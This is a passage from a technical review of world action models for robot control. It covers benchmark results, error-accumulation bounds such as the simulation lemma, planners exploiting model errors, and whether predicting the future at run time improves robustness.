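VITA can also improve a WAM's own control without a separate inverse dynamics model at run time. With VITA, LingBot-VA's success rate rose from 35.1% to 47.2% on LIBERO-Plus and from 19.2% to 31.6% on RoboTwin Hard after training on clean scenes. But *CoT-WAM* lists LingBot-VA at 69.5% on LIBERO-Plus, so these gains start from a weak version of the model and may be smaller for a stronger one.

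Fast-WAM gained less on LIBERO-Plus, rising from 51.5% to 55.9%. It improved in five of the seven categories, by about 20 points for new backgrounds and layouts, but did worse overall on the remaining two, image noise and camera changes. Zhao and colleagues also compared VITA with other additions to Fast-WAM's training:

| Addition to training | Unseen LIBERO tasks, % | LIBERO-Plus, % |
|---|---|---|
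| None | 11.2 | 51.5 |
| More training on the original objective | 11.5 | 50.9 |
| Matching DINO features of the recorded future | 11.8 | 54.0 |
| Making the recovered actions smoother | 14.5 | 51.5 |
| VITA | 23.6 | 55.9 |

Matching semantic features helped somewhat with changed scenes but hardly at all with new tasks. VITA doubled the success rate on new tasks, but it still failed in more than three-quarters of those trials.

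The result for smoother actions is relevant to EVA, which also uses a frozen inverse dynamics model to improve a video generator. Wang and colleagues penalize recovered actions that are jerky or exceed the robot's speed and acceleration limits. The penalty raised the share of videos in which people judged the arm's movement plausible from 70.5% to 91.4%, but success on the 21 RoboTwin tasks rose only from 45.8% to 52.3%. A smooth movement can still end two centimetres from the handle. However, EVA's penalty can be applied to any generated video because it doesn't require a recorded future for comparison.

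### Visual quality and usefulness for control

Visual quality is also a poor guide to control in benchmarks that score many generators. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 measures of video quality into one score. This score had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with the videos' usefulness for training a policy, and 0.360 with success when the model's predictions directly supplied the robot's actions. The last figure is rough because it covers only six models. None of the six did well, with best success rates of 20% and 35% on two RoboTwin tasks, compared with 77% and 66% for π0.5.

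In the expanded benchmark, *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), the commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 score among the best for image quality but reproduce the arm's recorded path poorly. On RoboTwin, Veo 3.1 scores 0.66 for image quality and 0.12 for the path, while Ctrl-World scores 0.35 and 0.48. Ctrl-World has an advantage on the path score because it receives the robot's actions as input. Veo 3.1 receives only an image and text, so it could score poorly for showing a different path that would also have worked.

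A test with touch sensors avoids that problem by comparing each system's predictions with its own success. Each model predicted both camera and touch-sensor images, and a separately trained decoder turned these predictions into actions. Genie Envisioner's touch predictions were more similar to the real images than Vidar's, scoring 0.456 against 0.278 on a standard measure. Yet Vidar inserted an HDMI plug in seven of ten trials and Genie Envisioner in none. Wan 2.2 had the best touch predictions, at 0.746, and inserted the plug in all ten trials, so accuracy has some bearing on success. But all three models failed every time at lifting a bottle, which a policy without a world model managed in eight of ten trials.

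Zhao and colleagues tested how well different measures identify which individual predictions will lead to successful execution, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Structural similarity, a common measure of image quality, scored 0.55, and similarity of DINO features scored 0.61. Agreement between the actions that AoE recovered from the predicted and recorded futures scored 0.79, and a geometric comparison of the gripper and object scored 0.82. All four measures need a recorded future, which a working robot doesn't have until after it acts.

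More accurate predicted futures would help, but they would not prevent every failure. In *WorldArena 2.0*, an action decoder given the true future images succeeded in 66% of trials on a bottle-adjusting task, compared with 32% without future images and 33% with shuffled ones. The decoder was clearly using the images, but it still failed in about a third of trials when they were correct.

Success in simulation can't reliably replace a real test either. Across the six models that *WorldArena 2.0* tested on a real two-armed robot, the rank correlation between success in the RoboTwin simulator and success on the real robot was 0.35, but with so few models this is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For example, the robot wiped a real table in five of ten trials using actions from CogVideoX, whose success rates on the two RoboTwin tasks were only 8% and 16%.

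## What happens when small errors accumulate or a planner exploits them?

An error too small to spoil one action can still spoil a task that takes hundreds of actions. Each prediction starts from the previous one, so a planner that looks 50 steps ahead relies on 50 predictions in a row. The planner's search can also favor the model's errors, because it looks for the action sequence with the best predicted outcome, and a sequence can rank first simply because the model overestimates its outcome.

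### From a 1% error to an empty guarantee

The **simulation lemma**, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds how much a model's one-step errors can change its estimate of long-term reward. Suppose the robot earns between 0 and 1 point at each step. The value V of a state is the expected total number of points from that state onward, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ) = 100 points.

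Let P be the true probabilities of the next state under some policy and P̂ the model's. Their total-variation distance ε is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If the rewards are known, the true value V and the model's value V̂ for the same policy differ by

V − V̂ = γ(P − P̂)V + γP̂(V − V̂)

The first term comes from the error in the next step. It moves at most ε of the probability between states whose values differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), so it is no larger than γε/(1 − γ). The second term carries forward the errors of all later steps. If D is the largest value error in any state, this term is at most γD. Therefore

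D ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γD, so D ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

If a model misplaces only 1% of the probability at each step (ε = 0.01), the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99 points on a scale of 100, which guarantees almost nothing.

The lemma is more pessimistic than it needs to be. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out, it adds a fresh error at every step until it has counted more than all the probability there is. They replace it with

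D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

which gives 49.75 points for the same numbers. No better bound is possible, because a two-state example reaches it. In the mug scene, suppose that the robot earns a point for every step in which it holds the mug. The model predicts that it will hold on forever, for a value of 100. In reality the mug slips with a probability of 1% per step and breaks, and the true value is 50.25.

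A robot that follows the model's best policy can lose up to twice the value error, because the model may underestimate the best policy's value and overestimate the value of the policy it ranks highest. Even the tight bound of 49.75 on that error therefore allows a loss of 99.5, which is nearly everything. Most errors do less damage than these worst cases, but a low one-step error doesn't by itself show that a plan will work.

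### Errors where the planner goes

The lemma also requires the error to be small in every state the policy might reach, whereas researchers usually measure it on recordings. Suppose 0.1% of the recorded steps approach the mug from the far side, and the model is completely wrong about those steps but right about all the others. The model's average error is 0.1% on the recordings, but 20% under a new policy that spends 20% of its steps on the far side.

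Ross and Bagnell (2012) account for this mismatch in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their bound multiplies the model's training error by a factor that includes the largest ratio of how often the new policy visits a situation to how often the training data contain it. That ratio is at least 200 in the example, and it is infinite if the policy visits a situation absent from the data.

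They also explain why a bad ratio is likely in practice. Where data are scarce, the model may badly underestimate the cost of an action, and a policy that minimizes predicted cost will then tend to choose that action. Researchers now call this **model exploitation**.

A planner can exploit a model's errors with very little search. Suppose it draws 300 action sequences for grasping a mug, all of which would miss, and the model wrongly predicts success for 1% of such misses. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one sequence looks like a success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The planner will choose that sequence, even though the model would be 99% accurate in a test on random sequences. If the planner uses the cross-entropy method, it then draws its next candidates near the overrated sequence, where the model may well make the same mistake.

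Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to run the new policy on the real system, add the results to the data, refit the model and repeat. Half of each new batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed source such as an expert. The bound then no longer depends on the new policy's ratio. In tests with a simulated helicopter, this method beat training on a fixed dataset whichever source was used. But it requires running a possibly bad policy on the real system, whether that means flying a helicopter or handling mugs.

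Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, separate the two sources of error. If ε_m is the model's error on the existing data and ε_π is how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the old policy's, then, with rewards of at most 1,

real return ≥ predicted return − 2γ(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² − 4ε_π/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and ε_m = 0.01, the deduction is 198 points if the policy stays the same (ε_π = 0) and 598 if ε_π is also 0.01. Taken literally, the analysis implies that the model should never be used. The measurements were more encouraging. Model error grew as the policy moved away from the data, but more slowly for models with more training data.

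### Accurate models that rank actions wrongly

Making a model's predictions more accurate does not always improve control. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem "objective mismatch". Training rewards a model for assigning high probability to recorded next states, but controlling the robot requires a model that can pick out the best action.

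An experiment on cartpole, a simulated task in which a cart has to balance a pole, showed the gap between prediction accuracy and reward. The researchers started with a model that let the planner earn a reward of 176. They then searched for changes to the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without making the predictions worse. The reward fell to 98, while the model's likelihood on its validation data slightly improved. A small change to the predictions at one critical moment was enough to change the plan.

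This was a deliberate attack, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen in practice. But across 1,000 ordinary cartpole models, Lambert and colleagues also found no clear link between reward and accuracy over the full range of states. The survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes predictive accuracy as often uncorrelated with the quality of the resulting actions.

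Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training data near the best path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best path in advance. Planning also got worse when the data lay too close to that path, because the model wasn't robust to small deviations. Fifty smooth demonstrations of the mug task could have the same defect.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, looked for the mismatch in single steps. They kept a recorded starting point and outcome fixed, then nudged the action in the direction that most reduced the model's prediction error. In many cases, the model's prediction for the nudged action was closer to the recorded outcome than its prediction for the action that had produced it. When they executed these nudged actions in the simulator, the results on average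 missed the recorded outcome, and larger nudges missed by more. A planner aiming for that outcome would have ranked the nudged action above the recorded one, even though the nudged action worked less well.

This is partly a result of the search itself, because a nudge can usually reduce the error in an imperfect prediction. But the wrong preferences also remained common in several settings at the largest nudge tested.

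Their training method, Action-Consequence Alignment (ACA), penalizes the model when nudged actions â fit the recorded outcomes better on average than the recorded actions a:

L_ACA = max(0, average of E(a) − E(â))

where E is the prediction error. It needs no new recordings. Wang and colleagues added it to LeWM, one of the planners that lost most of its success when the Push-T canvas changed colour, and to SMWM, which also learns to recover actions from pairs of images. These are success rates in per cent, with the stricter of two success criteria for the room and cube tasks:

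| Task | LeWM | LeWM + ACA | SMWM | SMWM + ACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 73.8 | 79.4 | 82.0 | 95.8 |
| Reaching with a two-link arm | 67.0 | 72.0 | 66.0 | 71.4 |
| Push-T | 81.0 | 83.2 | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Placing a cube | 30.8 | 34.0 | 66.2 | 72.4 |

ACA improved every result, but mostly by only two to six points. The researchers repeated the planning with five random seeds but did not retrain the models, so the smaller gains might not appear again if they did. They also tuned ACA's settings separately for each task.

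The wrongly preferred actions are also useful for training. When Wang and colleagues executed them and added the true outcomes to the training data, planning improved more than when they did the same with randomly nudged actions. This is similar to Ross and Bagnell's remedy, but it targets the model's mistakes when collecting data.

### When the predicted object goes its own way

A planner that gets a new image every few steps rarely needs long predictions, but a learned simulator has to generate a whole attempt from one real image. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven action-conditioned models in this role. Its recordings show real robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers, and most episodes last about two minutes. The study gave each model the opening image and the recorded actions, then compared the model's video with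 the real one.

The models followed the arm much better than the object. On AgiBot G2, a two-armed robot, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 for the arm's position over the first 30 seconds but 45.4 for the object's. IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. Every model showed this gap on every robot and with human hands. In one case, the predicted gripper lifted a piece of fruit that the real gripper had missed. In another, the predicted arm moved almost correctly but left open a drawer that the real arm had closed.

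The models' bias towards predicting success may explain some of these errors. But the training data for the models tested on the AgiBot G2 included misses, since about a fifth of the recorded attempts were failed or clumsy.

Fidelity also fell as the episodes went on. In the table, "outcome" measures how many conditions, such as "the cup is in the gripper", the predicted video meets at the end of each attempt. "Position" measures how closely the arm and objects in the video follow their real paths.

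| Model, on the AgiBot G2 | Outcome, first 30 seconds | Outcome, full episode | Position, first 30 seconds | Position, full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |

Cosmos 3 beat IRASim on the combined score for the first minute and then fell behind it, so choosing between them on a short test would have meant using the wrong model for long episodes. GE-Sim 2.0 held up best. It receives the planned gripper poses as maps aligned with the image, which may help it place the arm. It had also been pretrained on the AgiBot G1, which is closely related to the test robot. On a less similar robot, its lead over the next-best model shrank from 19.9 points to 6.8.

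A missed contact can make a prediction go wrong abruptly. Errors in free movement tend to build up gradually. For example, a gripper that drifts by a millimetre per step is at most 5 centimetres off after 50 steps. But if the real fingers close 2 centimetres short of the mug's handle while the model predicts a successful grasp, the error grows much faster. When the arm moves 30 centimetres to the saucer, the predicted mug moves with it and the real one stays where it was, so the error grows from 2 centimetres to 30.

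If a world model wrongly predicts that a gripper has grasped a mug, every later prediction may still be physically correct for a gripper that holds a mug. A more accurate rule for the later steps would not help, because the model is applying the right rule to the wrong state. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) notes that each interaction sets the starting conditions for the next. If a model has a 90% chance of predicting each contact correctly when the earlier ones were correct, it has only a 59% chance of predicting five in a row correctly.

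If a world model used to compare policies wrongly predicts a successful grasp, a bad policy gets credit for everything that follows. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) found that consistency over long predictions and robot-specific control matter more for judging policies than short-term visual realism.

### Shorter predictions and penalties

The simplest countermeasure is to predict fewer steps. With γ = 0.9, roughly the next ten steps count. For a one-step error of 1%, the simulation lemma then bounds the error in predicted return at 0.9 points out of 10, compared with 99 out of 100 when γ = 0.99.

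Janner and colleagues built a training method on this idea. It starts each predicted sequence from a recorded state and runs the model for only a few steps, so errors have little time to grow. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the method performed as well after 300,000 steps in the environment as a standard method without a model did after 3 million. On the one-legged Hopper, predicting a single step ahead kept much of the benefit. Sequences of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate to learn from.

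They also checked for exploitation on Hopper and found that predicted returns closely matched real ones. Exploitation is therefore avoidable, at least when the model receives joint positions and velocities instead of images and keeps getting new data from the current policy.

Short predictions have an obvious cost. A planner that looks two seconds ahead may choose a grasp that holds the mug now but lets it slip when the arm turns. A **learned value estimate** can stand in for the missing future. The planner then maximizes the predicted rewards for H steps plus an estimate V̂ of everything after them:

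r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴV̂(s_H)

This replaces a long chain of predictions with a single number, but the planner can exploit an error in that number just as easily. For example, Cosmos Policy's estimates were almost the same for failing and successful actions on one set of LIBERO tasks.

Another approach is to subtract a penalty from the predicted reward when a plan moves outside the training data. Designers can train several models separately and base the penalty on how much their predictions differ. They can also keep the new policy close to the one that collected the data. V-JEPA 2-AC uses a crude version of the same idea by limiting each action to about 13 centimetres. Janner and colleagues use a group of models and cite several studies in which such groups prevented the exploitation of model errors.

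However, models trained on the same recordings can make the same mistakes. If every demonstration ended with the mug in the gripper, they may all predict that a near miss will lift the mug. A strong penalty also keeps the robot from finding a better movement than the demonstrators used. After a distribution shift, every available action may be far from the data, in which case the penalty does little to help the planner choose among them.

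### What feedback can and cannot correct

Frequent replanning deals with accumulated error more directly, because each new plan starts from a real image. If the gripper has drifted a centimetre to the left, the planner can move it back.

Wang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the benefit of replanning. Under the strict criterion for moving between rooms, SMWM succeeded in 25.8% of trials when it carried out its first 25-step plan without looking again, and in 82.0% when it could replan after 25 steps and had 50 steps in all. Some of that gain comes from the extra steps. On Push-T, replanning and the extra steps made no real difference (81.6% and 81.4%).

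Feedback corrects the robot's estimate of the current state, but it doesn't change how the model predicts the effects of actions. After a missed grasp, the new image shows the mug still on the table. If the model still overestimates that grasp's chance of success, the planner may keep choosing it until someone stops the robot.

Some errors also can't be undone. In the earlier example, the robot has a 1% chance of dropping the mug at each step. If a dropped mug breaks, the true value is about 50 points. If it survives and the robot needs ten steps to pick it up again, the true value is about 91. The model makes the same one-step mistake in both cases and predicts 100, so its overestimate is more than five times as large when the mug breaks.

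Once the mug has broken, even an accurate new image can't help the planner, because no sequence of actions will put an intact mug on the saucer. The planner has to predict the drop before it commits to a grasp. That requires accurate predictions of rare failures, which robot recordings seldom contain, and a planning horizon long enough to include the moment when the mug slips.

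## Must the future be predicted at run time for the benefit to survive?

Generating a future takes time, and the generated video can drift back to the training scenes or put the gripper in the wrong place. A latent WAM avoids both problems by predicting video only in training, but researchers disagree about what it loses. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues) argues that prediction helps mainly as a training signal, so the robot can skip it at run time. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues) argues that skipping it removes much of the model's ability to cope with new conditions. *WAMotor* (2026), which proposes a way to speed up WAMs, lists several models on each side.

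### The case for skipping it

Yuan, Dong and colleagues compared four versions of one model. These are their success rates in per cent:

| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM: no future at run time | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Fast-WAM-Joint: denoises video and actions together | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| Fast-WAM-IDM: generates video, then infers actions | 91.3 | 98.0 |
| Fast-WAM without video prediction in training | 83.8 | 93.5 |

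Removing video prediction from training lowered the score by 8.0 points on RoboTwin and 4.1 on LIBERO. Removing it only at run time lowered the LIBERO score by less than one point and did not lower the RoboTwin score. When a real robot folded towels, the version trained without video prediction succeeded in only 10% of trials, far behind the other three versions. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to choose its actions, while Fast-WAM-IDM took 810.

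The averages are similar, but the results on some tasks differ greatly. In RoboTwin's clean scenes, Fast-WAM opened a microwave in 62% of trials and Fast-WAM-Joint in 3%, but Fast-WAM-Joint was better at placing a stapler on a pad (85% against 77%).

*M-WAM* (2026) reports a similar result. It prevents the features of the current scene from depending on the noisy future, so the model can skip denoising that future. Success on RoboTwin rose from 89.1% to 93.1%, and the model took 36.6% less time.

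Yuan, Dong and colleagues didn't test Fast-WAM under a real distribution shift. LIBERO's test conditions closely match its training data, and for RoboTwin the researchers trained on 25,000 of its randomized demonstrations.

### The same comparison in new conditions

Zhou, Ni and colleagues trained an explicit and a latent WAM with the same video generator, data and training budget. The two differ only in an attention mask, which determines which parts of a network can read which others. Both learn to predict future frames. In the explicit version, the action network can read the features at the positions reserved for those frames. In the latent version, the mask blocks it from doing so, and the model leaves those positions out at run time. The success rates in per cent were:

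| Test | Explicit | Latent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 97.75 | 96.85 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.72 | 53.75 |
| Standard LIBERO, 10 demonstrations per task | 96.95 | 88.50 |
| New tasks, no data | 6.25 | 2.10 |
| New tasks, after video without actions | 69.90 | 5.90 |

For the two rows on new tasks, they withheld one LIBERO suite at a time and trained on the other three. In the last row, the video network also learned from recordings of the withheld tasks with the motor commands removed.

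The first row agrees with Fast-WAM's results, but the other rows show effects that its tests missed. The 64-point gap in the last row probably arises because the model learns from the video what a new task should look like, for example a mug moving onto a hook. The explicit model's action network has learned from other tasks which movements produce which visible changes, so it can turn the new prediction into a movement. In the latent model, much of what was learned from the video is stored at positions that the action network can't read. Without the video, neither model has learned what the new task should look like, and run-time prediction hardly helps.

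Zhou, Ni and colleagues found a similar pattern on a real two-armed robot, scoring each trial by the share of sub-goals completed. Under familiar conditions, the latent model averaged 87.6% and the explicit model 87.0%. With new lighting, layouts or backgrounds, the latent model fell to 25.2% and the explicit model to 68.3%.

### Why one pass over noise can be enough

The explicit model normally runs its video network ten times for each action chunk, gradually turning noise into clean future frames. Zhou, Ni and colleagues stopped the video network after the first run, when its input for the future frames is still pure noise, and had the action network reuse the features from that run.

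On LIBERO's Spatial suite, the success rate with this single pass was 26 points higher than the latent model's under the LIBERO-Plus perturbations and almost 90 points higher on new tasks shown in video. The other nine passes added at most 1.8 points in any test and slightly lowered success under the perturbations. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the first pass, before the model had produced a usable picture.

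This is less strange than it sounds, because the network has to make a forecast even when its input is noise. Let *z* be the latents of the true future and *n* the noise. In flow matching, the network learns to output *n* − *z*. When it sees only noise, the current observation *o* and the task *g*, the output with the smallest average squared error is

n − E[z | o, g]

where E[z | o, g] is the average of all the futures that could follow. The network already has *n*, so what it has to work out is that average. Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, derive the same result. One pass therefore does predict the future, but as a blurred average.

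The extra positions don't help without this pretrained skill. When Zhou, Ni and colleagues filled them with learned vectors instead of noise, success on the Spatial suite fell from 87.5% to 59.8% under perturbation and from 97.2% to 10.6% on new tasks shown in video. Filling them with zeros lowered success by a similar amount. The video generator had often received noise in pretraining, but never zeros or learned vectors.

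The paper's own model, Simple-WAM, runs the video network once over pure noise and reuses the resulting features for the whole action chunk. Ordinary training rarely uses completely noisy futures, so Simple-WAM uses them in half of its training examples. It succeeds in 79.5% of trials on LIBERO-Plus, almost 12 percentage points more than the explicit model. It takes 75 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 287 for the explicit model. The latent model, which skips prediction altogether, takes 62 milliseconds, only 13 fewer than Simple-WAM.

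Simple-WAM's lead over the explicit model is 17 to 19 points for new starting poses, camera positions, backgrounds and image noise. Zhou, Ni and colleagues suggest that Simple-WAM does better because it leaves the future as noise, so a visual shift has no generated future to corrupt. This explanation fits the observation that a blue table turns browner with each denoising step. But Simple-WAM's training schedule also contributes. On the Spatial suite under perturbation, a single pass reached 83.3% with the explicit model's original schedule, about four points less than with Simple-WAM's.

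### How well the result holds up

*Faster-WAM* provides an independent test. It also makes one video pass over noise, but its action network reads the resulting features at only 8 of its 30 layers. In a matched comparison on LIBERO-Plus, it succeeded in 73.6% of trials, a jointly denoising model in 66.3% and Fast-WAM in 49.1%. A version of Faster-WAM without the future positions, trained from scratch in the same way, reached 51.0%, so those positions account for most of its gain over Fast-WAM. Replacing the joint model's repeated denoising with one reusable pass, without Faster-WAM's other changes, raised its score from 66.3% to 69.8%.

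In a strawberry-picking task on a real robot, Fast-WAM's success rate fell from 96.7% to an average of 45.6% under new backgrounds, new lighting and unfamiliar objects. The joint model averaged 55.6% in those conditions, and Faster-WAM averaged 71.1%. Faster-WAM was also faster than Fast-WAM on the same hardware (253 milliseconds versus 321) because its action network uses the video features less often.

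The benefit isn't always so large. *Foresight Without Seeing* (Huang, Wu et al., 2026) added noisy future positions to a version of Fast-WAM built on the older Wan 2.1 generator, and success on LIBERO-Plus rose only from 53.6% to 58.5%. The paper also tested a training signal from a frozen network that summarizes how the scene changes between a demonstration's current and future images. This signal alone raised success to 54.8%, but the two additions together raised it to 76.7%. Future positions may help little on their own because a forecast of the whole image doesn't emphasize the changes that matter for control. The action network is also never trained on partly clean futures, unlike Faster-WAM's. This could contribute, but it is probably not the whole reason, because Simple-WAM lost less than two points under perturbation on the Spatial suite when it was trained on pure noise alone.

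A more serious problem appears with varied training data. Kapoor and colleagues trained on DROID, which they describe as having 95,000 recordings from 564 scenes, and tested in places that the recordings don't cover. In simulation, Fast-WAM succeeded in 9.2% of trials and a model that generated the future first succeeded in 96.7%. On a real robot, the rates were 13.3% and 80.0%. Each task had only 20 trials per setting, but the gaps are far too large to be due to chance. The future-generating model also learned video before actions, whereas Fast-WAM learned both together. But training Fast-WAM in two stages made it worse, so that difference doesn't explain its low score.

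The generated futures succeeded, but an inverse dynamics model failed almost completely at recovering actions from generated video of new LIBERO tasks. DROID's variety probably helps, and the simulated tests were all pick-and-place tasks, which are common in robot recordings. The action network was also trained on the video generator's internal features instead of finished frames.

Kapoor and colleagues then tried a shortcut, running the trained, frozen video network for a single pass over random noise. This matched the future-generating model on LIBERO-Pro but succeeded in less than 3% of the simulated DROID trials, partly because a single pass predicts the average of the possible futures. If half the demonstrators grasp a mug by the handle and half by the rim, the average shows a gripper somewhere in between, which is no use for either grasp.

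Generating a complete future from random noise didn't solve the problem, because that future might show a grasp by the handle when the recorded action was a grasp by the rim. The action network then has to learn one movement from a picture of another. The squared error between generated and demonstrated futures was more than ten times as large on DROID as on LIBERO, where the demonstrations are so uniform that nearly any generated future resembles the recorded one.

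iWAM, their solution, trains the video network to jump between noise and a future in one step, in both directions. During action training, it first converts the demonstrated future into the noise that would have produced it. It then runs one pass from that noise towards the future and gives the resulting features to the action network, so the features and the recorded action belong to the same grasp. At run time it starts from random noise, which selects one possible future without drawing it. iWAM succeeded in 93.3% of the simulated trials, and a version with fewer action-denoising steps succeeded in 91.7% with about a sixth of the delay of generating the future. That version reached 85.0% on the real robot.

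Work on driving also favours some run-time prediction. In *The DAWN of World-Action Interactive Models* (2026), preventing the action network from using the predicted scene lowered the driving score from 87.9 to 81.6, though the model didn't need to simulate the whole future. *RISE* (2026) predicts only when the traffic scene makes prediction useful for planning.

### Robust models that skip the future

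ST-WAM and CSWAM are the main evidence that the benefit can survive without predicting the future at run time. Neither generates a future at run time, yet they reach 72.8% and 77.1% on LIBERO-Plus, well above Fast-WAM and close to Simple-WAM. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, ST-WAM also beats Fast-WAM-Joint, which does generate a future and scores 59.0%. At least for visual shifts, these results contradict Zhou, Ni and colleagues' broader conclusion that future modelling is required at run time.

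The ST-WAM and CSWAM results don't contradict the matched comparison, because both models also add semantic features and earlier frames that Fast-WAM lacks. Better information about the present can make up for a missing forecast, even if the forecast would also have helped.

ST-WAM also supports part of Fast-WAM's argument. A version of the same size trained without the objective of predicting future semantic features scored 62.9%, about ten points lower than the full model. Prediction can evidently improve a policy through training alone.

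The two approaches may help with different things. Many of the largest gains from future positions come when the current image is hard to read. In *Faster-WAM*'s matched test, success rose from 16.3% to 53.8% under camera changes and from 33.0% to 63.6% under image noise. Semantic features also help in these conditions, so the noisy positions may work partly by giving the network another chance to interpret the current image.

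The pattern is different when instructions are reworded. The explicit model in Zhou, Ni and colleagues' comparison succeeds in 94.8% of these trials and the latent one in 73.3%, while ST-WAM and CSWAM reach only about 80%. Kapoor and colleagues likewise saw Fast-WAM handle objects that the instruction hadn't mentioned, or abandon the right object after a missed grasp. A latent WAM may lose access to some of the video generator's ability to turn descriptions into visible changes. But PreWAM, which has a vision-language backbone and uses prediction only in training, scores 89.3%, so run-time prediction isn't the only way to handle reworded instructions.

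### An experiment that could decide

None of these studies tests the two changes separately and together in matched models. That would require four models with the same generator, robot data and training budget: one with neither change, one with semantic features and recent frames, one with noisy future positions, and one with both. If the future positions mainly help the network read the present, they should help little once it has the semantic features and recent frames. If they supply knowledge of what should happen next, they should still help considerably, especially on new tasks shown in video.

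A fifth model could test whether the benefit comes from the forecast or from the extra computation. It would have the same noisy positions, but its video network would learn to fill them with copies of the current frame. This would be a stronger control than learned vectors or zeros, which the generator had not been trained on. If the copying model did as well as the forecasting one, the benefit would come from extra processing of the current frame. If it did no better than a latent WAM, the content of the forecast would matter.

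The training recordings should be as varied as DROID's, with each noise sample matched to its demonstrated future as in iWAM. Otherwise, mismatched grasps in training could cause a poor result. Zhou, Ni and colleagues note that their conclusions come from a generator with 5 billion parameters and no robot pretraining, so the comparison would have to include larger and pretrained models.

These comparisons of explicit and latent WAMs leave out hidden changes in physics, such as a change in the weight inside a box. The tests should also include one. Only the box's motion would reveal the weight, so a latent WAM with memory might beat an explicit WAM without it.

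## Can a robot tell when its predictions have stopped being reliable, and adapt?

An explicit WAM gives the robot a prediction it can check. After the robot executes an action chunk, software can compare the camera image with the predicted one, without anyone labeling the attempt as a success or a failure. A latent WAM does not allow this check because it does not generate a predicted future at run time.

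### Comparing the prediction with the outcome

Ruan and colleagues call the match between the two images *action-state consistency*. If ô is the predicted latent at the end of a chunk and o the latent of the real image, the score is

c = exp(−0.1 × d(o, ô))

where d is the mean squared difference. A perfect prediction scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the error grows. They calculated it for Cosmos Policy in RoboCasa and for LingBot-VA in RoboTwin.

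A simple classifier based on this score separated successful from failed attempts with an AUC of 0.77 for Cosmos Policy and 0.88 for LingBot-VA. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5. These figures overstate the method's accuracy because they cover only the tasks on which successes had the higher average score. Ruan and colleagues also measured each score relative to other attempts at the same task, so a robot would need a record of earlier attempts to use the score this way.

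On some of the other tasks, such as turning on a tap, failed attempts scored higher than successful ones. Ruan and colleagues trace this to **background collapse**. If the gripper stalls beside the mug, the WAM predicts that nothing will move, nothing does, and the score is almost perfect. A successful lift changes more of the scene and is harder to predict, so it can score lower. An alarm could also check whether the scene is changing when it should, but the researchers used the amount of change only to explain the misleading scores.

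Large prediction errors early in an attempt can give a useful warning of failure. *World-Coherent Decoding* (Zhang, Ito and colleagues, 2026) compared LingBot-VA's predictions with the outcomes over the first three chunks of each attempt. The robot failed in 4.9% of attempts in the quarter with the smallest errors and 21.2% in the quarter with the largest. Nearly four in five attempts in that last quarter still succeeded, so stopping at every warning would interrupt many attempts that would have succeeded. Maes and colleagues found that prediction error was a poor guide to failure in latent planners too.

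### Choosing a future before acting

Checking the outcome can't correct the chunk of actions the robot has just executed, so several methods sample multiple futures and choose one before the robot moves. Ruan and colleagues sample eight, average their predicted latents, and have the robot execute the actions attached to the future nearest that average. This requires no training or extra data, and it adds little delay if eight processors work in parallel.

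On RoboCasa, this raised success only slightly, from 66.6% to 67.3% in 1,200 trials. In RoboTwin's clean scenes, it raised LingBot-VA's success from 90.2% to 93.0% in 500 trials. Chance could explain either gain, and neither test introduced a deliberate shift. An ideal version on RoboCasa reset the simulator, executed every candidate and chose the one whose prediction best matched its actual outcome. It reached only 68.0%, so better estimates of consistency would probably not have helped much.

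Distribution shift creates a more basic problem for this method. Suppose that all the candidates would lead to the same real outcome *o*. Each predicted future can then be written as

ôᵢ = o + b + eᵢ

where *b* is the error that all the candidates share and eᵢ is the error of candidate *i* alone. If ē is the average of the individual errors, a candidate differs from the average future by

ôᵢ − (o + b + ē) = eᵢ − ē

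Comparing sampled futures doesn't reveal an error they all share. If the model is biased towards predicting success, all eight sampled futures could show success for a grasp that will miss. Averaging them removes random differences between samples, but not a mistake that the network learned in training.

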